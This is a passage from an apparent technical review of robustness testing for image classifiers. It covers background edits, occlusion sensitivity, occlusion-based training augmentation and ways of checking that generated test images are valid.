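| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
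| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

When an edit replaced the huskies pulling a sled with schnauzers, ResNet-50 no longer recognised the dog sled. Few training photographs would have shown schnauzers pulling a sled, so the network had probably learned huskies as part of the class.

Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence in the correct label most, followed by changes of medium. Prabhu and colleagues measured the absolute change, |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|, which treats a rise in confidence the same as a fall. A high value therefore shows that the classifier is sensitive to an edit, but the edit may have increased its confidence in the correct label.

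The control shows that redrawing an unchanged scene is harmless, but a new caption can still distort the object. Malik and colleagues checked this on their own 1,000 photographs, where *LANCE*'s background edits cut the average accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers by 12.3 points. When they masked out the backgrounds, accuracy was still well below the originals on the edited images, so much of the drop must have come from damage to the objects.

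Wrong labels may also contribute to the accuracy drops. People who looked at 50 of *LANCE*'s images found the original label plausible 95% of the time. The other 5% is about as large as the accuracy drops, which range from 4 to 8 points. One edit turned a typewriter labeled "space bar" into a stapler, which made the label wrong.

### Ordinary edits and worst cases

Most of these edits are "natural" in the sense that the program does not consult the classifier while it paints. An optimised edit does the opposite. Malik and colleagues adjust the generator's latent z and the text vectors e to make ResNet-50's error as large as possible:

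max over z and e of L(f(x′), y)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label y a lower probability. After 30 rounds of adjustment, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. The other six ImageNet classifiers were not used in the adjustment, yet they scored only 14% to 32% on the same images. Many of the weaknesses are therefore common to several networks.

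These numbers do not estimate how often a classifier fails in use, because the program searched for failures. Xiao and colleagues ran a simpler search over existing backgrounds. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. A search can succeed this often even if each background rarely misleads the classifier. If every background had an independent 2% chance of misleading the classifier about a given object, a search through 100 backgrounds would succeed for 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of objects.

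Optimised edits are still useful for finding weaknesses that a random sample would miss, such as backgrounds that mislead a classifier unusually often. The most misleading insect background in ImageNet-9 caused a network to predict "insect" for 52% of the objects from other classes. But optimisation also makes the label less reliable, since nothing in the formula prevents the generator from adding a second recognisable object behind the first.

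Natural edits resemble a sample of ordinary cases only if their prompts describe ordinary cases. A drop in accuracy on beaches, streets and kitchens is a better guide to everyday errors than a drop on red backdrops, even though no program optimised either set.

### Choosing fair backgrounds

Background invariance testing checks whether a classifier's output for an object stays stable when the scene behind it changes. Testers usually choose the new scenes at random. Liao and Chen, in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, argue that different random choices can lead people to different conclusions about the same classifier. They instead select scenes by how closely their contents relate to the original photograph.

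Their method has four steps.

1. A scene-recognition model lists keywords for the photograph, such as "sky" and "tree".
2. The program follows links from these words to related ones, such as "botanic garden" and "water".
3. It finds background images that contain the words, at various distances from the original.
4. It pastes the object into each scene, blends the edges and keeps the first result for each keyword that scores above a threshold for realism.

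The links come from counting which things appear together in a large image collection:

confidence(a → b) = share of images with both a and b / share of images with a

If "sky" appears in 400 images and "tree" appears in 240 of them, the link from "sky" to "tree" has a strength of 0.6. The link from "tree" to "sky" can have a different strength, because "tree" may appear in more or fewer images than "sky".

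Liao and Chen then plot how the classifier's response changes with the distance of the scenes. In their tests, four networks with the same average and worst-case accuracy produced different patterns. A tester would want to know, for example, whether a network fails in familiar settings or only in remote ones. Liao and Chen report that choosing scenes by keyword gave the best balance between varied tests and consistent human judgements.

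The replacement backgrounds are pasted from existing scenes because a diffusion model painted fish into the sea and insects onto flowers. Fish and insect are both ImageNet-9 classes, so these images had two possible labels. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because of this risk.

An implausible background can be an unfair test even when the object is intact, because surroundings are real evidence. Suppose that a blurry animal could be a dog or a wolf. If its appearance within each class does not depend on the scene, the evidence combines as follows:

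odds of dog to wolf = (evidence from the animal) × (odds in that kind of scene)

In an invented example, an animal's appearance favours "dog" over "wolf" by 3 to 1. Inside cars, dogs outnumber wolves by 1,000 to 1, so the combined odds are 3,000 to 1 for "dog". In a snowy forest where wolves outnumber dogs by 10 to 1, the odds become 3 to 10, and "wolf" is the better answer. If a tester has pasted a dog into the forest, the classifier is marked wrong for using the scene sensibly. If the dog is clearly visible and its appearance favours "dog" by 1,000 to 1, the forest reduces the odds only to 100 to 1, so answering "wolf" would be a fault in the classifier.

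The share of implausible scenes in a test set also affects the average error rate. If a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary scenes and 30% of implausible ones, a test set with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 16%. If implausible scenes make up 1% of the images in use, the actual rate is about 2.3%. A developer may still care about the implausible scenes if errors on them would be dangerous, but should report those results separately.

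### Do vision-language models still depend on the background?

Early tests gave mixed evidence on whether learning from captions of many kinds of scene makes models like CLIP less dependent on typical backgrounds. In *ImageNet-E*, CLIP without further training lost 15.3 points on the more complex backgrounds, while a conventionally trained network of similar design lost 8.4. CLIP also lost 4.9 points on the control, so part of its larger drop came from the diffusion process. In *ObjectCompose*, EVA-CLIP lost 11.2 points on coloured backgrounds and CLIP lost 18.3, but with the caption prompt EVA-CLIP lost slightly more than CLIP.

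*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) is a larger test of 35 models, including CLIP. People used an inpainting network to remove the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and discarded unconvincing results. A program then pasted objects from 918 classes into the empty scenes.

Their measure of semantic distance differs from the one used at Oxford. The last layer of an image classifier holds a list of weights, u, for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance between classes i and j is:

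D = 1 − (u_i · u_j)/(‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The researchers put this distance on a common scale for ten classifiers, then averaged it. For a scene from which a bird has been removed, another bird is a near object and a television is a distant one.

Accuracy fell in all 35 models as the distance grew, by roughly 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest objects. Rough edges are unlikely to explain the decline, because near and distant objects were pasted the same way. The decline remained after adjustments for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible boundaries. CLIP's accuracy also fell, so training on language had not removed its dependence on context.

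The shape of the decline depends on how one defines distance. Measures based on CLIP's text encoder or on WordNet, a dictionary of related words, gave different curves. The decline was clearest when distance measured how different classes look to image classifiers, which may not match what people find implausible. For some backgrounds, mostly human settings rather than nature, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background.

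The removal test in the first table uses the empty scenes. Six representative models identified the missing object correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. When the researchers instead put the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points. The models therefore depend mainly on the object but still benefit from its usual setting.

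A network can misclassify an image with a new background even when it has detected the object. Bersch and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, which divides a picture into small patches and combines them into one prediction, on 75,000 composite images. In some errors, many patches pointed to the correct class but the final output did not. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the second-ranked class corrected 4,277 of them but made 456 correct predictions wrong. The researchers chose the rule's settings using the same images, so it might do less well on new ones.

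CLIP dates from 2021, so its result in a 2026 test does not establish how the newest multimodal models behave. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from 13 segmentation models tested on edited photographs. Models that accept any class name as text had stronger networks and much more training data than models with a fixed list of classes, but were no more robust to changes in an object's size and position.

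## What happens when part of an object is hidden?

A classifier that ignores the background may still depend on one part of the object. For example, it might recognise dogs only by their faces and fail when a headrest hides the face. Covering parts of the object can reveal this. Developers also train classifiers on partly covered images, hoping the classifiers will learn to use more of the object.

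### Sliding a patch over the photograph

Occlusion sensitivity is the change in a classifier's output when a patch covers a given part of the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a heat map of how covering each part of the image affects the classifier's output.

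*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives the calculation as a relative drop. If p is the probability of "dog" for the original image and p_i is the probability with the patch at position i, the score for that position is:

s_i = 1 − p_i/p

The program adds this score to every pixel under the patch, then divides the finished map by its total. Suppose a classifier gives the photograph of the dog in the car a 0.90 probability of "dog".

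| Region under the patch | Probability of "dog" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Chest | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Car seat | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Sunglasses | 0.94 | −0.04 |

These numbers are invented, but negative scores do occur. *Grad-CAM* (2016) suggests that they may mark evidence for a competing class. ImageNet has a class for sunglasses, so covering them could make "dog" more likely.

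Other objects in the image also affect positive scores. One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The network may still have detected the dog's body, but it scored the ball higher.

The map also depends on the size of the patch. *Grad-CAM* compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommends 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. On an image 224 pixels wide, moving a 35-pixel square in steps of 7 pixels gives 784 positions, and the classifier has to run once for each.

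Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places. If the classifier can recognize a dog from either the head or the legs, covering only one of them changes its output little, so both receive low scores. Covering both together would show that the classifier needs at least one of them.

A sliding patch also leaves a classifier untested at the positions it skips. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define a stricter property in *OccRob*, which requires the predicted class to stay the same wherever a patch of a given size lies, including at positions between whole pixels. Their tool searches for a proof that the property holds or a counterexample. They tested it on six fully connected networks, a simpler design than most image classifiers use. The problem is NP-complete even for these networks, so no known method solves every case quickly.

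### Covered images as training data

Three widely used training methods cover random parts of images. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced Cutout, and *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) proposed a similar method with more varied shapes. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) filled the covered area with part of another photograph.

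| Method | Region | Fill | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | A square of fixed size | The average colour of the training images | Unchanged |
| Random Erasing | A rectangle of random size and shape | A random value for each pixel | Unchanged |
| CutMix | A rectangle of random size with the image's proportions | The same region of another training image | A mixture of both labels |

Cutout centres the square on a random pixel, so part of the square can fall outside the image. DeVries and Taylor found that allowing this was essential for good results, probably because the network then trains on some images that are mostly uncovered. On CIFAR-10, they used 16-pixel squares on images 32 pixels wide. A square that fits entirely inside the image covers 25% of it, but the average coverage is about 19%.

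Random Erasing works as follows.

1. With a probability of 0.5, leave the image unchanged and stop.
2. Choose an area between 2% and 40% of the image.
3. Choose a ratio of height to width between 0.3 and 3.33.
4. Choose a random position. If the rectangle does not fit inside the image, return to step 2.
5. Replace every pixel in the rectangle with a random value.

CutMix changes the label as well as the image. With m equal to 1 inside the rectangle and a equal to the rectangle's share of the image, the new image and label are:

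x′ = (1 − m)x_A + m·x_B

y′ = (1 − a)y_A + a·y_B

If a cat photograph supplies a quarter of the pixels in a dog photograph, the label becomes 0.75 "dog" and 0.25 "cat". The training loss combines the two classes in the same proportions:

L = −0.75 log p(dog) − 0.25 log p(cat)

The network does best on this image by giving "dog" a probability of 0.75 and "cat" 0.25. The program draws a number *a* uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes the rectangle √*a* times as wide and as high as the image. A rectangle that covers a quarter of the image is therefore half as wide and half as high as the image.

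Labels mixed by area don't take into account what the pixels show. The pasted quarter might contain only carpet from the cat image or cover the dog's entire face, but the label is the same. Even so, Yun and colleagues got worse results with simpler labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, a large convolutional network had an error rate of 14.47% with area-based labels, 15.17% when each class always received half the label, and 15.89% when the class with the larger area received all of it. Without CutMix, the error rate was 16.45%.

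All three methods usually improve accuracy on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, Cutout reduced a network's error rate from 3.87% to 3.08%, and Random Erasing reduced it from 3.80% to 3.08% on the same type of network. On ImageNet, Yun and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's error from 23.68% to 22.93% with Cutout and to 21.40% with CutMix. But Cutout alone slightly increased the error of their CIFAR-100 network.

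Zhong and colleagues also tested noise spread over the whole image by replacing random individual pixels in half of the CIFAR-10 training images. When they replaced a fifth of the pixels, about the average area of the erased rectangles, the error rose from 5.17% to 6.25%, whereas Random Erasing lowered it to 4.31%. Scattered noise leaves some pixels of every part of the object visible, while a block can remove an entire part and force the network to use the others.

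Training on covered images also helps with covered test images. When random pixels hid half of each CIFAR-10 test image, the error rate was 75.04% after ordinary training and 56.36% after Random Erasing. The test used the same kind of patch as the training, so it is weak evidence about objects such as coats, branches or fences. In a somewhat harder test by Yun and colleagues, CutMix protected ResNet-50 against blank holes almost as well as Cutout did, even though CutMix never leaves a blank hole in a training image.

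### Hiding a dog's head or its flank

A random square rarely isolates one part of an object. Suppose a dog's head is 60 pixels square and well inside an image 224 pixels wide. A square that covers a quarter of the image hides the whole head in only about 22% of its possible positions, and it always hides a lot besides the head.

Semantic occlusion instead uses the outline of a part. A tester can draw it by hand, get it from a segmentation model or take it from PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with outlines of object parts. To find out whether the head matters more than the flank, the tester should cover equal areas of both. Otherwise the larger part may seem more important only because covering it hides more of the dog.

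The simplest way to test how much a classifier relies on an animal's head is to cover the head with a patch, then cover the flank instead with a patch of the same area, shape and colour. In an invented example with 1,000 photographs, a classifier gets 920 right without a patch, 850 with the flank covered and 700 with the head covered. Covering the head lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points, but covering the flank lowers it by 7. The 15-point difference is a better estimate of how much more the head matters than the flank.

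A patch in the exact shape of a head may still reveal the head's outline, so a plain rectangle is safer. People also need to check that the correct answer can still be determined from what remains visible. A dog is still recognisable as a dog when its head is hidden, but it may not be possible to tell its breed.

In a related experiment, Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same facial part, either one eye or the nose, in each. They then measured how consistently the network's internal features changed across the photographs. In the network's fifth layer, covering the same facial part produced more consistent changes than covering random parts of the dog. The difference nearly disappeared in the seventh layer. The fifth-layer result suggests that the network had learned something about eyes and noses as parts, but the experiment did not measure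 how much those parts affected accuracy.

For training, choosing meaningful parts seems to matter less. DeVries and Taylor first designed Cutout to cover the places that most strongly activated the network, often heads, legs or wheels, but found that random squares worked just as well. Zhong and colleagues trained an object detector on images with random rectangles erased, either anywhere in the image or inside the known boxes around objects. The standard detection score rose from 69.1 without erasing to 70.5 with rectangles anywhere, 71.0 with rectangles inside the boxes and 71.5 with both. Over many rounds of training, random patches eventually cover every part, so a network gets much of the same training without part outlines.

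### When the patch changes the answer

A patch removes part of the image, but it also adds a shape that the classifier may never have seen in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can distort a test in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50. With half of each image covered at random, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of black squares somewhat resembles.

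The network often changed its answer even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's new answers had little to do with the original object. A tester who attributed these changes to the missing content would overestimate how important that content was.

Changing the colour does not solve the problem. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of the sliding test that replaces grey with random pixels, but these also form an unusual patch. Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours with LIME, a method that removes different combinations of regions to estimate how much each region contributes to a prediction. For ResNet-50, the regions that LIME ranked highest agreed across colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would.

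Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because each small square of the image is a separate input, called a token. The tester can delete the tokens for the hidden region, so the network receives no black or grey pixels in their place. With this method, a small transformer usually still gave its original answer or a related one. But the hidden region must follow the grid of squares, so a tester cannot trace a muzzle exactly.

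Retraining is another remedy. After Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, it changed its answer much less often when they covered squares in the test images. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so testing it may not reveal which parts the original network used.

Inpainting avoids an artificial patch, but if a dog's body is visible below the mask, the generator will probably paint another dog's head, which restores the evidence the tester wanted to hide. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their heads. A grey patch over the head would make it fail, correctly showing that the head matters, but an inpainted head would leave the prediction unchanged and make the head seem irrelevant.

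Averaging the classifier's outputs over many fillings does not remove this problem. If nearly every filling contains a dog's head, the average mostly reflects images with heads. It therefore estimates the classifier's output when the hidden region is filled with content guessed from the surroundings, rather than its performance on images with no visible head.

To hide the head realistically, the tester has to paint something in front of it.

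| Treatment of the head | Is a head still visible? | Other reasons the answer might change |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | No | The patch is an unusual shape |
| Deleted tokens | No | The image is incomplete |
| Inpainted cushion in front of the dog | No | The cushion adds evidence for another class |
| Inpainted dog's head | Yes | The new head differs from the old one |
| Inpainted car seat in place of the head | No | The dog appears to have no head |

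The cushion is the most natural of the fillings that hide the head, since people often see objects partly behind other objects. Painting the seat over the head looks much stranger. A fair comparison would paint the same cushion over the flank too, so that the effect of adding a cushion largely cancels out. The tester must also check that the generator did not paint an ear or muzzle around the cushion's edge.

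### Real obstructions

Artificial patches are useful for comparing classifiers only if they predict how well the classifiers perform when real objects block the view. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a dataset called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO). It contains about 88,000 images of objects, cropped from videos and sorted into 23 classes, mostly animals. Labels from the original video collection divide the images by how much of the object is hidden: none, up to half, or more than half.

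The researchers also covered objects in the clear images with white, black, noisy or zebra-striped boxes, or with objects cut from other photographs. They took 14 versions of seven model types, already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on the clear images alone. The table gives the accuracy of the seven basic versions. CompositionalNet is a convolutional network designed to handle hidden parts, and DeiT and Swin are vision transformers developed after ViT.

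| Model | Clear | Up to half hidden, real | Up to half hidden, black box | Up to half hidden, pasted object | Over half hidden, real | Over half hidden, black box | Over half hidden, pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 64.6% | 56.5% | 32.1% | 46.4% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 59.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 75.5% | 58.7% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
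| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 77.7% | 66.6% | 49.6% | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 36.7% | 37.6% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 72.9% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| Swin-B | 89.1% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 59.4% | 78.5% | 69.8% |

For most models, real obstructions were much harder than black boxes. Swin-B lost 14 points when real objects hid up to half of the target but only about 1 point when a black box did. ViT-B showed the opposite pattern, ranking eighth of the 14 versions on real obstructions at this level and last on every artificial kind. DeiT-B has nearly the same design but a different training procedure, so the design alone probably does not explain ViT-B's poor results on artificial obstructions.

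Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute when ranking models. They ranked the 14 versions under each of the six kinds of occlusion, and the rankings agreed far more than random ones would (p below 10⁻⁸ at both levels). But five of the six kinds were artificial, so agreement among those five could account for much of the result. The models that did best on clear images also tended to do best on covered ones, so the similar rankings may mostly reflect general accuracy.

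Artificial patches are less useful for judging whether a particular change helps, because an improvement on them may not carry over to real obstructions. CutMix raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4% when striped boxes hid more than half of the object, but lowered it slightly, from 49.6% to 48.0%, when real obstructions hid that much of the object. CompositionalNet likewise did well in earlier tests on vehicles with artificial obstructions but came last on the real obstructions in IRUO.

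The size of the gap between real and artificial obstructions is uncertain because the two sets show different scenes. Naturally hidden objects may also be smaller or more blurred, and the thing blocking them may be another animal of the same class. A fairer comparison could use video frames of the same animal just before and after something blocks the view.

Kassaw and colleagues also asked 20 people to each classify 200 images from a set of 552. They removed small and blurry images and excluded the two people who did worst relative to others on the same images. The best model was Swin-B trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

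| | Clear | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |

There were 184 images at each level, so the gaps of 2.5 and 2.8 points amount to about five images each. The test is too small to establish how far ahead people were. But it shows that hiding part of an object makes the task harder for people too, so a tester should not count the whole drop in accuracy as a fault in the classifier.

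People had a clearer advantage when the obstruction had many gaps, like a fence or leaves. In a further test with artificial obstructions, Swin did almost as well as people when solid boxes hid much of the object, but much worse when grids or slanted lines did. Small scattered squares, up to 4 pixels wide, also lowered Swin's accuracy more than larger squares that hid the same share of the image. Swin usually divides images into patches 4 pixels wide, so fine obstructions may cover part of nearly every patch, while large ones leave many patches intact. Only five people took part in each of these tests.

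### Greying out the obstruction

If the obstruction misleads a classifier, covering it with plain grey might help. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) tested this in *OASIC* on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 types of car. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large and varied set of images, and covered parts of the photographs with cut-outs of plants, smoke or rubble. When they trained the classifier only on clear images, plants and rubble reduced its accuracy more than grey patches of the same size did. Attention maps showed the network's focus shifting from the car to the plants and rubble.

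OASIC handles each test image in four steps.

1. A program compares small regions of the image with clear reference photographs, one for each type of car. It gives each pixel a score from 0 to 1 for how unusual it looks.
2. It chooses a threshold that best separates high scores from low ones and paints the pixels above it grey.
3. It averages all the scores to estimate how much of the image the obstruction covers.
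4. It selects a classifier trained for that amount of covering.

For the last step, the researchers trained a series of classifiers. The first was trained only on clear images, the next on images with grey patches covering up to 10% of the image, and so on up to 100%. Each did best on test images that were covered about as much as the maximum in its training. If the estimate for an image is 0.62, OASIC uses the classifier trained with up to 60% covered.

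The score for the complete system, AUC_occ, is the area under a graph of accuracy against the share of the image covered. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, this area is the average accuracy over all amounts of covering. Suppose accuracy is 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% when obstructions cover 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the image. Averaging each neighbouring pair gives 80%, 55% and 25%, and their mean, about 53%, is the score.

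OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained only on clear images and 18.5 points higher than one trained on images with plants in front of the object. Training with plants in the images therefore added only about 5 points. Gijzen and colleagues report that both the grey masking and the choice of classifier contributed to OASIC's larger gain.

These results do not show that grey is a neutral fill, because OASIC's classifiers were trained on grey patches. A similar remedy worked for ResNet-50 in the study by Jain and colleagues. A classifier not trained on grey patches might perform worse under the same masking.

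The system also has trouble finding the obstruction when little of the car remains visible. When rubble covered a fifth of the image, the system gave a randomly chosen covered pixel a higher score than a randomly chosen visible one 94% of the time. This fell to 58% when rubble covered four fifths of the image, and guessing would give 50%. All of the obstructions were artificial, so the gains may be smaller for objects behind real hedges and fences, which reduced the accuracy of IRUO's models far more than one would expect from tests with black boxes.

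## How can one tell that a generated image is a valid test?

When a classifier fails on a generated image, the cause may be a flaw in the image. Repainting may have turned a dog into a fox, so "dog" is no longer the correct label. The generator may have produced a patch of fur that nobody would recognize as an animal. Or the picture may look normal but contain faint traces of the generator, such as unusual fine texture, that change the prediction by themselves. These problems can occur independently, so a tester has to check for each.

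| Question | Example of a bad test | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image still show the class on its label? | A fox labelled "dog" | People name what they see |
| Does it belong to the classifier's domain? | Fur without an animal | People can answer "none of these" |
| Did the generator's traces alone change the prediction? | A normal-looking dog that the classifier calls a cat | A control edit |

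A classifier has to return some class for any image, whereas a square-root function can reject a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore count an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently assign it one of the domain's labels. Their definition covers only the second question in the table, and they measure separately whether the original label still fits. A valid test image has to meet both conditions, but it does not have to look realistic, since a crudely edited image can still clearly show a dog.

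### How invalid images distort a failure rate

In an invented example, a tester makes 1,000 edits and counts a failure whenever the classifier's output differs from the label.

| | Failures | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Invalid images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All images | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The apparent failure rate is 17%, but the rate on valid images is 10%. Invalid images make up only a tenth of the test set, but they account for 80 of the 170 reported failures (47%) because the classifier's answers are marked wrong on most of them. These 80 failures are false alarms.

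If q is the share of invalid images, and f_i and f_v are the failure rates on invalid and valid images, then:

share of false alarms = q·f_i / (q·f_i + (1 − q)·f_v)

The share of reported failures that are false grows as the classifier improves. If the failure rate on valid images fell from 10% to 2%, there would be 18 real failures and still 80 false ones, so 82% of the reports would be wrong. Riccio and Tonella cite a similar result from an earlier experiment of theirs, in which the failures a generator found were more likely to be invalid for a good classifier than for a poor one.

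People do not need to inspect all 1,000 images. They can find the 90 real failures by checking all 170 failures, and they can estimate how many of the other 830 images are invalid by checking a random sample.

An automatic filter saves more work but introduces its own errors. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the invalid images and 10% of the valid ones, regardless of the classifier's output. The remaining 830 images include 97 failures, of which 16 are false alarms. The apparent failure rate is 11.7%, much closer to the true rate of 10%. But a filter may also tend to reject unusual images, which are often harder to classify. If 45 of the 90 valid images it removes are real failures, the failure rate on the remaining valid images drops to 5.6%, which makes the classifier look better than it is.

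### Similarity to the original image

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the edited image, it is:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is its variance, σ_xy is the covariance between the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The image's score is the average over all windows.

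Requiring a minimum average similarity to the original image works for mild noise or compression, where any large difference is damage. But inpainting often makes large changes on purpose. Suppose a dog fills 40% of a photograph and the generator replaces the car around it with a beach. The untouched dog scores 1 and the new background might score 0.1, for an average of 0.46. A tester who required 0.95 would reject the image even if it were perfect. The same threshold could accept an image in which 4% of the area had changed completely, which may be enough to add the bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

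Computing SSIM only outside the mask avoids penalising the new content, but the score then doesn't measure that content. If the program copies the original pixels back after inpainting, the score will be close to 1 whatever the generator has painted.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, compared this kind of screening with human judgement. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN, to blend an image of one class towards another until the classifier changed its answer. Their program kept images that met an SSIM threshold of 0.95 and a limit on pixel differences. For each setting, two people then judged whether each of 25 screened images was a valid example of its original class, and discussed any disagreement.

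Only 11 of the 25 images generated from MNIST's handwritten digits were valid, compared with 13 of 25 for CIFAR-10 and 23 of 25 for Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Similarity to the starting image was therefore a poor guarantee that the label still applied on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tested truncation, which pulls the generator's internal code w towards the average code w̄:

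w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Lower values of ψ give more typical images. At ψ = 0.6, the number of valid images rose to 20 of 25 on MNIST and 17 of 25 on CIFAR-10. The valid images also became more alike, with the average perceptual distance between MNIST images falling from 0.194 to 0.152. Each image accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences between settings could be due to chance. Guidance in diffusion models involves a similar trade-off, but Merabishvili and colleagues did not test it.

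### Realism and agreement with the prompt

FID does not compare an edited image with its original. A network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features in a set of real images, r, and a set of generated ones, g:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the values on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike overall, so the score cannot identify which images are bad. It also does not use labels. If a generator turned 50 dogs into convincing cats and 50 cats into convincing dogs, FID might hardly change, although all 100 labels would be wrong.

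CLIP similarity does apply to single images. CLIP turns the image and a text such as "a dog with glasses" into vectors u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) checked both scores against human ratings. They tested four image editors. One was InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions. In the other three, a multimodal language model (LLaVA, CogVLM or GPT-4V) described the desired result and Stable Diffusion generated it. Twenty doctoral students with experience in testing image classifiers and similar systems rated the results from 0 to 5 on three qualities: whether the requested change had happened (alignment), whether everything else had stayed the same (faithfulness), and whether the whole image made sense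 (validity). For each kind of edit, the researchers used 50 seed images and two raters.

The table covers four edits to dog photographs: a library background, clothes, bionic legs and glasses. The human score is the average validity rating across the four edits. The Inception Score, another measure for whole sets of images, is higher when a classifier's predictions are confident and varied.

| Editor | Human validity rating | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
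|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 3.9 | 93.95 | 23.93 |
| GPT-4V | 3.7 | 88.67 | 14.82 |
| LLaVA | 3.6 | 88.09 | 14.51 |
| CogVLM | 3.4 | 89.65 | 13.71 |

The editor that human raters scored highest ranks last on FID. The Inception Score ranks the four editors in the same order as the raters, but with so few editors the agreement could easily be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that both measures are unreliable for such edits because they combine realism and variety in a single score.

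CLIP similarity barely distinguished the editors. For the dogs in clothes, GPT-4V had the highest human alignment rating, 2.3, and InstructPix2Pix the lowest, 0.7, but InstructPix2Pix had the slightly higher CLIP score, 0.50 compared with 0.49. Scores on a CLIP-based measure of faithfulness were between 0.95 and 0.97 for every editor on all four edits, while the human ratings ranged from 2.5 to 4.5.

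Filtering generated images with CLIP biases the test when the classifier being tested is also based on CLIP. A CLIP classifier compares the image with a text for each class and returns the closest match. If the filter keeps only images that are closer to "dog" than to any other class, the same CLIP model will classify every remaining image as "dog". Its accuracy will be 100% because the filter has removed all its failures, including those on valid images. A different version of CLIP may share only some of these errors, but the results will still be biased in its favour.

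Wang and colleagues suggest having a multimodal model describe each edited image and comparing the description with the intended result. This could catch a missing pair of glasses that a single similarity score does not reveal. Like CLIP filtering, however, it is less reliable if the describing model and the classifier make the same mistakes.

### Similarity to the training data

Another kind of check tests whether an image resembles the classifier's training data. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. A VAE trained on the same images as the classifier should rebuild similar images well and dissimilar ones badly, so the check marks an image as invalid if its reconstruction error is large.

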